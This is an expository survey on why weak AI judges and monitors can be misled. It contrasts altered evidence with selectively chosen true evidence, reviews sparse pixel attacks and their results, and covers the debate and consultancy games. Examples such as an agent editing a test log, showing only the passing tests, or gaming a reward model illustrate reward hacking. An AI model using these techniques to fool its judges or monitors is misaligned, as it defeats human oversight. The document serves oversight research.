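# Sparse adversarial evidence against weak AI judges

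## Altered evidence and chosen evidence

In AI oversight, a judge (or overseer) is a model that accepts, rejects or scores another AI system's answer or action. A weak judge is less capable than the system it judges, or sees less of the relevant material. Developers use weak judges because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce, and because the most capable model available is often the one that needs checking. The worry about weak judges comes from older research on image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into classes. Changing a handful of pixels can make a classifier name the wrong class, even when any person would still name the right one. A judge that sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable is also a classifier, so it may have the same weakness, and the system it judges may be well placed to exploit it.

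In a toy example, a judge model must name a handwritten digit after seeing 4 cells of a picture divided into a six-by-six grid. There are 58,905 possible sets of 4 cells. Some are informative, such as the cells around the crossing of an 8, and others show background that could belong to any digit. If the cells are picked at random, the judge gets a small but unbiased sample. If a second system that sees the whole picture picks them, and is rewarded whenever the judge answers "8", then the judge's accuracy on pictures of other digits depends on how well that system searches the 58,905 possibilities. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used a similar game, with single pixels instead of cells, to model oversight in which the strong system has an overall view that the judge lacks.

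Let d be the number of features in the full input, k the number the judge sees, and r the number an adversary has altered. A feature may be a cell, a pixel, a word or a file. In the toy case, d is 36, k is 4, and r is 0 if every cell is genuine.

### Where judges work, and why they see only part

Most judges in use today are language models. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) define such a judge as a function that takes the samples under evaluation and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some examples, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. They report that these judges are used in benchmarks, reinforcement learning, automated evaluation and AI-assisted review. Their definition does not require the samples to contain everything relevant to the verdict, and in practice the samples often don't.

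A reward model is a judge whose score trains another model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as the judge. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and the reward is the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75. The model being trained first reasons in a private section, and the judge reads only the visible response that follows.

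Length is a simpler problem for graders of answers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on replicating machine-learning papers from scratch. Each submission is a whole code repository, and grading one by hand can take an expert tens of hours. The automated judge ranks the files, which the agent under evaluation wrote, by relevance to the requirement it is grading and reads the top ten.

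Safety detectors decide whether a model's response is harmful. Some are classifiers trained for this one job, and others are ordinary chat models with a grading prompt. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares both kinds and cuts every response to its first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before scoring. Monitors of AI agents can have an even narrower view. The small monitor in *StopLoss* (2026) predicts whether an agent will fail from at most its last three steps. It gets up to 700 characters of each action and 900 of each result, with text removed from the middle if the total still exceeds 1,600 tokens. The system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) compacts tool outputs and removes repetitions to fit an agent's log within a fixed length limit, and truncates the log only if that isn't enough.

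A judge can also hear a case, through consultancy or debate. In consultancy, one system proposes an answer and picks all the evidence for it. In debate, a second system, rewarded for opposing the first, also picks evidence or makes arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares the two as ways for a weaker model to label a stronger model's answers right or wrong. Irving and colleagues designed debate partly for questions about material too large to show anyone in full, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the whole internet. The debaters reveal small parts of it as they go.

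Showing the judge more of the log would not necessarily help. According to *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), the accuracy of models that score agent logs is roughly steady below 4,000 tokens and falls sharply beyond 32,000, where several models do worse than chance. So a person or program has to choose what the judge sees.

That decision limits the judge even without an adversary. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, studies a simulated customer-support agent and a judge that reads only the customer's request and the final reply. An agent that issues a refund without the required eligibility check sends the same reply as one that did the check. The judge therefore has to give both runs the same verdict, apart from random variation, and a more capable model would have the same problem. With the randomness switched off, the judge gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 such pairs.

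A judge can be weak because it sees less than the agents it judges or because it is less able, and experiments often use one kind of weakness as a stand-in for the other. Irving and colleagues wanted to study agents that think better than the judge but had none available, so they used agents that know more. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges see the problem and the complete answer but are worse at the task than the model that wrote the answer. A result about judges with a restricted view may not hold for judges with a full view and less ability.

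### How to count a failure

The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ, however large each difference is. The rows 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 differ in the third and fifth places, so their L0 distance is 2. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a colour pixel once even if its red, green and blue values all change. Other researchers count each colour channel separately, which matters when comparing figures across papers.

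An attack on a classifier searches for a change to the input that produces a wrong verdict. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives the usual criterion for images, which is that the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. The margin is the score the classifier gives the true class minus the highest score it gives any other class. The adversary may change only a limited number of pixels, but may set each of them to any value.

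The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the judge's verdict becomes the one the attacker wants. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that a given attack fails to flip. Say a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and an attack flips 63 of those 90. The attack success rate is 70% and the robust accuracy is 27%. (Papers on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, also report an "attack success rate", but they mean the share of attempts that drew a harmful response, and a judge supplies that number. Gao uses "flip rate" for attacks on the judge itself.)

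Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack. A better attack may flip more images, so the figure is only an upper bound on the share of images that the classifier gets right under every attack. Certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that a verdict stays the same under every alteration of up to r features, and the largest such r is the certified radius. If an image has a certified radius of 8, no change to 8 or fewer pixels can change the verdict. Suppose that 20 of the 100 images above are correctly classified and certified at r = 8, and that the best known 8-pixel attack leaves 27 correctly classified. The number of images that no 8-pixel attack can break is then between 20 and 27.

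*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes using a certificate as a yes-or-no check on each incoming input. The user relies on the verdict if the input passes and abstains otherwise. A failed check does not mean that an attack exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls certificates rigorous "but often conservative". Certificates for large models usually come from randomized smoothing, which decides by the average verdict over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. In a variant called randomized ablation, each copy keeps k random features and hides the others.

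### Two ways to mislead a judge

Suppose an AI agent runs five software tests, and two fail. It can alter the evidence by editing the log so that all five appear to pass. It can also leave the log alone and show the judge only the three tests that passed, without telling a lie.

Altered evidence is an input in which the adversary has changed up to r features to any values. Chosen evidence is k true features of the input that an adversary selects and shows to the judge while hiding the rest. The pixel game of Irving and colleagues allows only selection. The debaters cannot lie about a pixel, but a dishonest one may pick pixels to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues state that debate fails if the revealed material can be false.

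Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, turn the same restriction into a definition. A feature selector, for them, is a function that takes an input and returns some part of it, so whatever it sends is really there. They set two selectors to work on one classifier, Arthur. Merlin picks features that should lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks features that should lead him to the wrong one. Arthur cannot tell who sent a feature, and may answer "Don't know". Completeness is the probability that Arthur is right on Merlin's features. Soundness is the probability that Morgana does not fool him, and "Don't know" counts in his favour. (A related paper, *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023), calls the selected feature itself a certificate, which has nothing to do with proofs of robustness.)

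A judge that withstands alteration may not withstand selection, so testing for the first does not establish the second. Simple arithmetic shows this. Suppose 24 of the 36 cells in an image point to class A, the right answer, and 12 point to class B. A judge reads all the cells and goes with the majority, with ties going to A. Each cell an adversary alters moves one vote from A to B, so after r alterations A has 24 − r votes and B has 12 + r. B wins only when 12 + r > 24 − r, or r > 6. The adversary must therefore alter at least 7 cells, almost a fifth of the image. The same inequality gives a certificate of radius 6, meaning that altering up to 6 cells cannot change the judge's answer.

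If the judge still uses the majority rule but the adversary chooses which 4 cells to show, the adversary can pick 4 of the 12 B cells, in any of 495 ways, and the judge sees unanimous evidence for the wrong class. The adversary alters nothing, so r is 0. If the cells were picked at random, B would have a majority in 5,775 of the 58,905 possible draws, just under one in ten. So most of the damage comes from the selection, and less from the small sample. Showing more cells helps the judge only slowly. With 23 cells, the adversary can still show 12 for B and 11 for A. Selection stops working at 24 cells, which is two thirds of the image.

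A judge that sees 36 cells and one that sees 4 follow the same rule, even if one might call them different judges. A tester who had measured that rule only on complete images would have reported a robustness of 6 cells and learned nothing about the danger of a 4-cell view. Counting hidden cells as altered does not bring that view within the certificate. Levine and Feizi give hidden pixels their own symbol, distinct from black, and by that count a view of 4 cells is at L0 distance 32 from the full image, far outside a certificate of radius 6.

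Conversely, a judge can be safe against chosen evidence for B but vulnerable to a single alteration. Suppose every true B image has a seal in one of its cells, no A image has one, and the judge answers B only when it sees the seal. No selection of cells from an A image can produce a false B, whatever k is, because the image contains no seal. But forging a seal in one cell is enough to produce one.

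Even that safety holds in only one direction. When the image is truly B, an adversary can leave the seal out of the 4 cells it shows, and the judge will not answer B. Wäldchen and colleagues would not count the judge as fooled if it then defaults to "Don't know", but if it defaults to A, the adversary has caused an error just by selecting which cells to show.

In text, evidence is usually altered by insertion. Gao keeps a harmful response word for word and puts a sentence of refusal in front of it, or adds a 20-token string that an algorithm has optimized against the judge. This is altered evidence even though all the original evidence is still present, because the adversary has added features to the judge's input. Here r is the number of added tokens. Strict L0 distance fits badly, because a sentence at the front shifts every later word. Changing the wording can also change the right verdict,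 so this has to be checked. Gao had two people read a sample of the responses whose verdicts had flipped to see whether the harm was still in them.

Chosen evidence is also familiar in text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which studies language models as fact-checkers, gives its judges a separate verdict for conflicting cases, including claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression.

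When the other system wrote everything the judge reads, like the solutions in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the evidence is harder to classify because there is no unaltered original to compare it with. It is probably best treated as altered, since the system controls what the features are as well as which of them appear. But r may then be as large as the whole text, so results about small r cover only part of what such a system can do.

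### The argument from image classifiers to judges

The case for expecting weak judges to fail as image classifiers do comes down to a short argument:

1. Classifiers fail when an adversary alters a few features of the input.
2. A weak judge is a classifier that decides on few features.
3. The system under oversight can influence those features, and it searches for the ones that work.
4. Therefore, small inputs can mislead weak judges.

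This sounds better than it is. The word "few" refers to r in premise 1 and to k in premise 2, and the two examples with 36 cells show how little one has to do with the other. If the overseen system can write to the judge's evidence, premise 1 applies more or less as it stands. If it can only select, the argument needs a different first premise:

1a. Classifiers fail when an adversary selects the few true features that they see.

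Attacks on pixels do not establish 1a, however well they work. Neither premise 1 nor 1a is true of every judge. The majority judge is a counterexample to premise 1 for any r up to 6, and the seal judge is a counterexample to 1a for false verdicts of B. Both premises therefore have to be claims about the classifiers that people actually train, and only experiments can settle those claims.

Premise 2 also needs care, because whether a small k is a weakness depends on who chooses the cells. It is a weakness against an adversary that selects them. But if the judge draws its own cells at random, an adversary that has altered a few of the 36 cannot count on the judge seeing any of them. Randomized ablation relies on this.

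Premise 3 does not require the overseen system to intend to deceive. Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that ordinary reinforcement learning agents already learned to fool their reward functions. Kenton and colleagues describe the same process with an AI judge, where training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including answers that earn it through the judge's systematic errors. Repeated attempts can also get bad answers past a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes attacks that optimize against a judge's score from strategies that generate many candidates and collect the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and its errors are independent, at least one of 100 bad answers will get through about 63% of the time.

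When inputs have many features, an adversary cannot check every possible selection to find the most misleading one, as *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) notes. A frozen judge is fixed before the adversary optimizes against it, so the adversary can keep exploiting an error once it finds one, whereas a trained judge keeps learning from the adversary's evidence and may stop making that error.

Direct tests on judges bear on the conclusion whatever becomes of the premises. As for the premises themselves:

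- Premise 1 gains support if attacks with a small r break most of the correct verdicts of good classifiers, including those trained to resist, and loses it if certificates of a useful radius turn out to cost little accuracy.
- Premise 1a gains support if true but selected features steer judges to wrong verdicts on most inputs, and loses it if a judge keeps its accuracy against the strongest selector that anyone can run.
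- Premise 2 gains support if the verdicts of real judges hinge on a few words or a single passage, and loses it if they draw on the whole record or on checks that the judge carries out itself.
- Premise 3 gains support if a judge's scores rise during training while the answers get worse, and loses it if the evidence comes through a channel that the overseen system can neither write to nor select from.

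## Attacks that change a few pixels of an image

Most of the evidence on premise 1, that classifiers fail when an adversary alters a few features, comes from two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 1,024. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually resize its images to 224 by 224, which makes d 50,176. An adversary that alters 20 pixels changes about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.04% of an ImageNet image, and ordinary classifiers then fail on most images. Networks trained on sparse attacks fail much less often, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which attack is used to measure it.

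### Why the search is hard

The adversary chooses which r pixels to alter and what colour to give each. For r = 20, a CIFAR-10 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of pixels, and each set allows a vast number of colourings. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest alteration that works is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

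Attacks that are allowed to change every pixel slightly avoid this by following a gradient. The gradient gives, for each colour value in the image, how fast the margin (the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes) changes as that value changes. The attack shifts all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, moves back to the nearest permitted image if the changes exceed the limit, and repeats.

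Under an L0 limit, an attack that steps along the gradient and then cuts back to r pixels works poorly, because the set of permitted alterations is non-convex and the attack easily gets stuck. For example, if the limit is 20 pixels, two permitted alterations can change 20 pixels each with no pixel in common. The point halfway between them changes 40 pixels, so it is not permitted. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports this problem with PGD₀, an early attack of this kind.

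The gradient can also mislead because it describes small movements, while a sparse attack usually pushes its few pixels to extreme colours. Suppose a pixel has red 0.2, green 0.6 and blue 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin's gradient in those channels is −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. According to the gradient, the best move is to raise red to 1 and lower the other two to 0, and the predicted fall in the margin is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.63. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the true change can differ from the prediction by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how fast the gradient changes as the pixel changes. With three channels the possible error is 1.5λ, so the prediction guarantees a fall only if λ is below 0.42.

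In practice the predictions are poor. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and the true effect of altering one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on ImageNet it was around zero or negative. On one ImageNet network, altering the pixels in the top 0.1% by predicted effect should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020.

### From saliency maps to random search

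The first sparse attacks relied on the gradient. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues computed how each pixel of a handwritten digit affects each of the network's outputs. They then changed the pixels that, by this calculation, would do the most to make the network output a chosen wrong digit. The attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average. It requires access to the network's weights.

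Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the budget to a single pixel and used only the network's output probabilities. Their algorithm keeps a population of several hundred candidates, each of them a position and a colour. It combines old candidates into new ones, and a new one replaces its parent if it moves the probabilities further in the desired direction. On three networks, the attack flipped 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. (The better-known figures of 64% to 73% come from a noisier set of images, and they include images that the networks had already got wrong.)

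*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an even simpler search. The attack starts with a fixed number of random pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for others and keeps the new set only if it improves the attack's loss. It needs the class scores but no gradients. When the attack altered 50 pixels and made at most 10,000 queries per image, two standard ImageNet networks misclassified 98.2% and 95.8% of images. Under PGD₀, which uses gradients, they misclassified 87.0% and 81.2%.

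Zhong and Liu then made better use of the gradient with sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD). They write the alteration as a product of two arrays. One holds a colour change for every pixel, and the other, the mask, holds a 1 for each of the r selected pixels and a 0 for the rest. A mask of zeros and ones cannot change gradually, so the attack keeps a continuous score for every pixel, updates the scores by gradient and selects the r pixels with the highest scores. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row, the attack draws new scores at random. One version updates the colour changes of the selected pixels only, and another updates those of all pixels. Neither version is always stronger, so Zhong and Liu combined both with Sparse-RS into sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds on it.

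σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, makes the count of altered features itself smooth. A value that has changed by x contributes x²/(x² + 0.001) to the total, so a change of 0.5 counts as almost 1 and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09. Gradient steps can then shrink the total, and the attack resets small changes to zero as it goes. It looks for the smallest alteration that works, and it counts colour values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. It is therefore at some disadvantage in tests that fix a number of pixels in advance.

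### Proposing and accepting

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats a sparse attack as a local search. A proposal rule picks the next set of pixels and colours to try, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search moves there. Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and accepts only those that improve the loss. sPGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, even those that worsen the loss. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), also uses the gradient to propose changes but accepts only those that improve the loss.

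With r = 20 on a CIFAR-10 image, one step of GRS goes like this:

1. GRS scores every pixel with the gradient at the current image. Each of the 1,004 unaltered pixels gets the predicted fall in the margin from its best extreme colour, which was 0.63 in the example above. Each of the 20 altered pixels gets an estimate of what its alteration currently contributes.
2. It draws some pixels to add and equally many to drop, 16 of each at first and eventually one. The chance of adding a pixel is proportional to exp(z/4), where z is its score in standard deviations from the mean. A pixel one standard deviation above the mean is therefore only 1.28 times as likely to be added as an average one. For drops the chance is proportional to exp(z), with z highest for the pixels that seem to contribute least, so the same lead makes a pixel 2.72 times as likely to go.
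3. It sets each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
4. It runs the network on the resulting image. If the margin has fallen, the new set replaces the old one, and if the margin is below zero the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the search stays where it was.

(Step 1 is slightly simplified, because GRS computes the scores from the gradient of a related loss while the margin is 0.5 or more.) GRS also avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a move. The gradient doesn't change until then, so the search would otherwise keep returning to a few highly ranked pixels that don't work. GRS treats the two rankings differently because the drop score is more accurate than the add score. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the drop score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect, compared with 0.06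 to 0.12 for the add score.

Step 4 matters far more than the rest. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, the share of CIFAR-10 images it failed to break (the robust accuracy) rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points, depending on the network. On one network it rose from 4.6% to 26.1%. The other choices had small effects on CIFAR-10. In a close variant of GRS, using random colours raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing the pixels uniformly at random raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

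An idealized case in the paper helps explain the gap. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack may alter 20, and it succeeds once 10 of those are helpful. Suppose the gradient carries no information about which pixels help. An attack that accepts every proposed change then has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of success at each step. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it never gives up a helpful pixel for a useless one. Real networks are messier, but checking the true loss has the same advantage there, because a bad gradient wastes some proposals but cannot undo the search's progress.

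### How many images survive

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. All figures come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which gave each attack 10,000 steps or queries. For sPGD, the table shows the stronger of its two versions on each network. Rows that cover several networks give the range.

| Network | r | Sparse-RS | sPGD | sAA | GRS |
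|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 (d = 1,024)** | | | | | |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nine networks trained against other perturbations | 20 | 5.8–18.2 | 5.8–15.4 | 4.7–13.7 | 3.1–11.8 |
| ResNet-18 trained with sAT | 20 | 35.2 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-18 trained with sTRADES | 20 | 61.4 | 80.5 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
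| **ImageNet (d = 50,176)** | | | | | |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 20 | 20.0 | 23.9 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Three ResNets trained against other perturbations | 20 | 12.7–19.8 | 14.4–27.2 | 11.4–19.1 | 10.5–20.3 |
| Three ResNets trained against other perturbations | 50 | 6.5–9.5 | 5.3–10.6 | 4.2–7.6 | 4.0–7.7 |
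| Three ResNets trained against other perturbations | 100 | 4.1–6.8 | 1.3–4.8 | 1.3–4.6 | 1.3–3.4 |
| XCiT (a transformer) trained against other perturbations | 20 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 46.1 | 44.6 |
| XCiT (a transformer) trained against other perturbations | 50 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| XCiT (a transformer) trained against other perturbations | 100 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 14.5 |

Premise 1 holds for the standard networks. When an attack changes five pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, or half a per cent of the image, the networks classify only about 6% of the images correctly. When it changes ten, they classify almost none correctly. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels, or a tenth of a per cent of the image, has nearly the same effect.

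The networks "trained against other perturbations" learned to resist small changes to any number of pixels. This helps a little against sparse attacks. With five altered pixels, one of the nine CIFAR-10 networks still classifies about 45% of images correctly, compared with 6% for the standard network. Its accuracy falls to 4.6% at 20 pixels and below 1% at 30. The ImageNet transformer is the outlier in this group, with 44.6% accuracy at 20 pixels and 14.5% at 100.

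The networks that best resist sparse attacks were trained on them. In adversarial training, developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. Zhong and Liu's method sAT does this with 20-step sPGD attacks, and sTRADES adds a loss function that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. The sTRADES network classifies 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. It still classifies 58.0% correctly when GRS changes up to 20 pixels, so the attack flips only about a third of the correct classifications. The sAT network is weaker, and its robust accuracy under sAA falls from 72.9% at 5 pixels to 19.5% at 30.

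Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, explain why such training is difficult. A tiny change in the network's weights can change which pixels are the worst to alter, so the training signal changes abruptly. They found this even when the adversary may alter only one pixel. By smoothing the loss, they raised robust accuracy under sAA to between 63.0% and 65.5% at 20 pixels, but accuracy on unaltered images was about 82%, seven points below that of the sTRADES network. GRS lowered the sTRADES network's robust accuracy by about three points from the sAA figure, and it might lower the robust accuracy of these networks as well.

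So premise 1 needs a qualification. Changing a few pixels overturns most correct verdicts of networks not trained against sparse attacks, including many networks that resist other attacks. But at r = 20, known attacks do not overturn most verdicts of the best sparse-trained networks.

### When a failed attack means little

The sTRADES network would look much safer if it were tested only with weaker attacks. The two versions of sPGD leave 84.0% and 80.5% of the images unbroken. σ-zero leaves 85.8%, PGD₀ 85.1%, and GreedyPixel, which alters pixels one at a time in an order fixed by the gradient at the original image, leaves 83.3%. These attacks come from several research groups, and their results differ by less than six points. But GRS leaves only 58.0%, and 56.3% of images survive both GRS and sAA.

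Agreement among the weaker attacks provides little evidence here because they all depend on the gradient in similar ways. On this network, the gradient's ranking of pixels to add has a correlation of −0.17 with their true effect, which is slightly worse than a random ranking. Training against sPGD has probably done more to make the gradient mislead sPGD than to remove the network's errors. Sparse-RS, a random search that ignores the gradient, gets to 61.4%. But a tester cannot rely on random search alone, since on the ImageNet transformer at 50 pixels it leaves 40.3% unbroken, while sPGD leaves 30.5%.

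Training against a weak attack can give an even more misleading result. Zhong, Huang and Liu trained a network against a single-step version of sPGD. The network classified 90.4% of images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under sAA. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 77.5%, and any tester should be suspicious when a network scores higher under attack than without one. In Zhong and Liu's experiments, two networks trained against PGD₀ had accuracies of 56.0% and 61.1% under PGD₀ but 2.4% and 4.5% under sAA.

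A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, particularly if the defender trained against that attack or a similar one. Testing with more attacks helps when they have different weaknesses. Even GRS is not always the strongest attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, it leaves 6.4% of images unbroken, while sAA leaves 4.7%. Only a certificate gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### What carries over to judges

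The adversaries in these experiments can give a pixel any colour, even one that looks out of place, and many can read the classifier's gradients. A system under oversight often lacks these freedoms.

Sparse-RS does almost as well as GRS without using gradients. When changing five pixels on the standard CIFAR-10 network, it fails on 6.8% of images, against 6.0% for GRS. It needs many queries and a score that shows whether a change helped. A reward model provides such a score during training, though the score may be coarse. The eight-vote judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues can return only nine different rewards, so a small improvement may not change the reward. A judge that answers only "accept" or "reject" gives even less information. Thousands of queries about one case also take far more computation with a large language model than with a small image network. GRS needs under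 three minutes on one graphics card for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

An adversary without access to the judge can develop an attack on a similar model. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered about 1% of each image's pixels, always along two crossing lines, and optimized the changes on one model that matches images with text. When other models answered questions about the altered images, their accuracy fell by up to 44 percentage points. Those models represent images in similar ways, which is probably why the attack transfers. Hu and colleagues also limited the size of each change, so their result doesn't depend on conspicuous pixels.

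The freedom to set a pixel to any value is harder to carry over to text. An attacker can't move a word slightly towards another word, so every change is a large step. Checking each step against the judge's actual score should therefore matter at least as much as it does for pixels. The altered text may also have to pass as a real log or answer, a requirement that doesn't apply to a bright green dot in an image.

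Judges may also be easier targets than image classifiers in one respect. A judge that only accepts or rejects can make only one error on a bad answer, which is to accept it, as the adversary wants. With more classes, causing a particular error is harder than causing any error. Most of the figures above count any wrong class as a success, but when Su and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong class out of nine, their one-pixel attack succeeded only 3.6% to 6.0% of the time.

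These attacks all write false pixels into an image that the classifier sees in full, so they don't test premise 1a, which is about true features that an adversary selects.

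## Image judges shown a few true pixels

The closest tests of premise 1a are games in which a classifier, acting as the judge, sees only a few pixels of an image, chosen by other systems. All the pixels are genuine, so r is 0. A judge trained on random pixels is easy to exploit when one system picks all the pixels and searches hard for those that make the judge most confident. Having an opponent pick half of the pixels prevents most of this damage. Training the judge on selected pixels also prevents it, and the opponent then adds little.

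### The pixel debate of 2018

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. Their judge is a small convolutional network with two inputs, a map of which pixels are visible and the values of those pixels. They trained it on only k random nonzero pixels from each image, which are pixels containing part of the pen stroke, and then froze it. The judge classifies 48.2% of new images correctly from four such pixels and 59.4% from six.

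Two debaters see the whole image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and Irving and colleagues assign these roles in advance. The debaters take turns revealing one nonzero pixel until k are visible. The judge compares its scores for the two digits, and the higher score wins. Neither debater is a neural network. Each picks its next pixel by Monte Carlo tree search:

1. The search plays the game forward from the current position until k pixels are visible.
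2. It runs the judge on those pixels and records which debater would win.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times, returning more often to moves that have turned out well but also trying neglected ones.
4. The debater reveals the pixel that the search tried most often.

An image with 100 nonzero pixels has about 1.2 billion six-pixel sets, so the search covers only a small part of them. But it tests its moves on the actual judge and image, which few attackers of a deployed judge could do.

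The liar must also commit to a false digit before any pixel is visible. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of these games. They also tried a version without this commitment, in which the liar wins if the judge's top class is any wrong digit. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the debates, this is the share of test images on which the honest debater wins, averaged over who moves first.

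| k | Random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Making the liar commit to a digit adds 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Without the commitment, the honest debater needs a single set of pixels that rules out nine digits, and the liar can switch from "3" to "5" if the visible pixels favour a 5. Once the liar has committed to "5", the honest debater can look for pixels that a 5 would not have, and can choose a different set for each lie. The judge's task is also easier because it only has to compare two scores and can ignore the other eight.

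Moving second helps because the second player can respond to everything the first has shown. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater wins 68.4% of the time when it moves second and 51.0% when it moves first. With the commitment, the gap shrinks to about three percentage points.

The lies that succeed are mostly claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. When the judge sees random pixels, its errors are spread more evenly over the digits. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels, which show where there is ink but not where it is missing. An 8 covers most of the strokes of a 5 and adds more, so nearly every inked pixel of the 5 is also consistent with an 8. The honest debater could refute the lie by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rule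 forbids it.

With the commitment, the liar wins on 14.8% of images with four pixels and 11.1% with six. This is weak evidence about premise 1a in either direction, because the liar picks only half of the pixels and an honest expert picks the rest. Irving and colleagues didn't test what happens when one system picks them all. (*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) later generalized the pixel game into a theoretical model called feature debate.)

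### Many random views instead of one

The 2018 results compare debate with a single set of random pixels. A stronger baseline would let the judge look at many random sets and take a vote.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) retrained the 2018 judge and again got 59.4% accuracy on random views of six pixels. The judge then voted on between 256 and 67 million random views of the same image. For the median test image, about 30% of the votes would have to change to alter the result, which implies that the judge chose the right digit on about 80% of the views.

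These images were favourable, however, because Guan and colleagues kept the first 50 on which 256 views gave a clear majority for the right digit. They needed cases with stable results to test a way of checking large computations with little compute. Their figures show that voting can be very stable on such images, but not how often it is right on MNIST as a whole.

Voting combines information from thousands of random views, which together cover the whole pen stroke. The judge is still weak on any one view, which contains only six pixels.

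### Four cells out of 36

In August 2026, researchers published a new version of the pixel game that includes both consultancy and an average over random views. As in the toy digit example, the judge sees 4 cells of a six-by-six grid, but here the other cells are set to zero. A mask is a choice of 4 cells, and there are 58,905 possible masks. The players may choose any cell, including a dark one, so an honest player can now show that ink is missing.

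The researchers used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a "whitened" version of each. Whitening transforms each class so that all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A linear classifier can then do no better than guess, so a network has to rely on more complex patterns. But the transformation uses the true label of every image, including the test images, and may leave traces of that label in the image. That could explain why a classifier that sees full images is more accurate on whitened FashionMNIST (97.0%) than on the original (90.5%).

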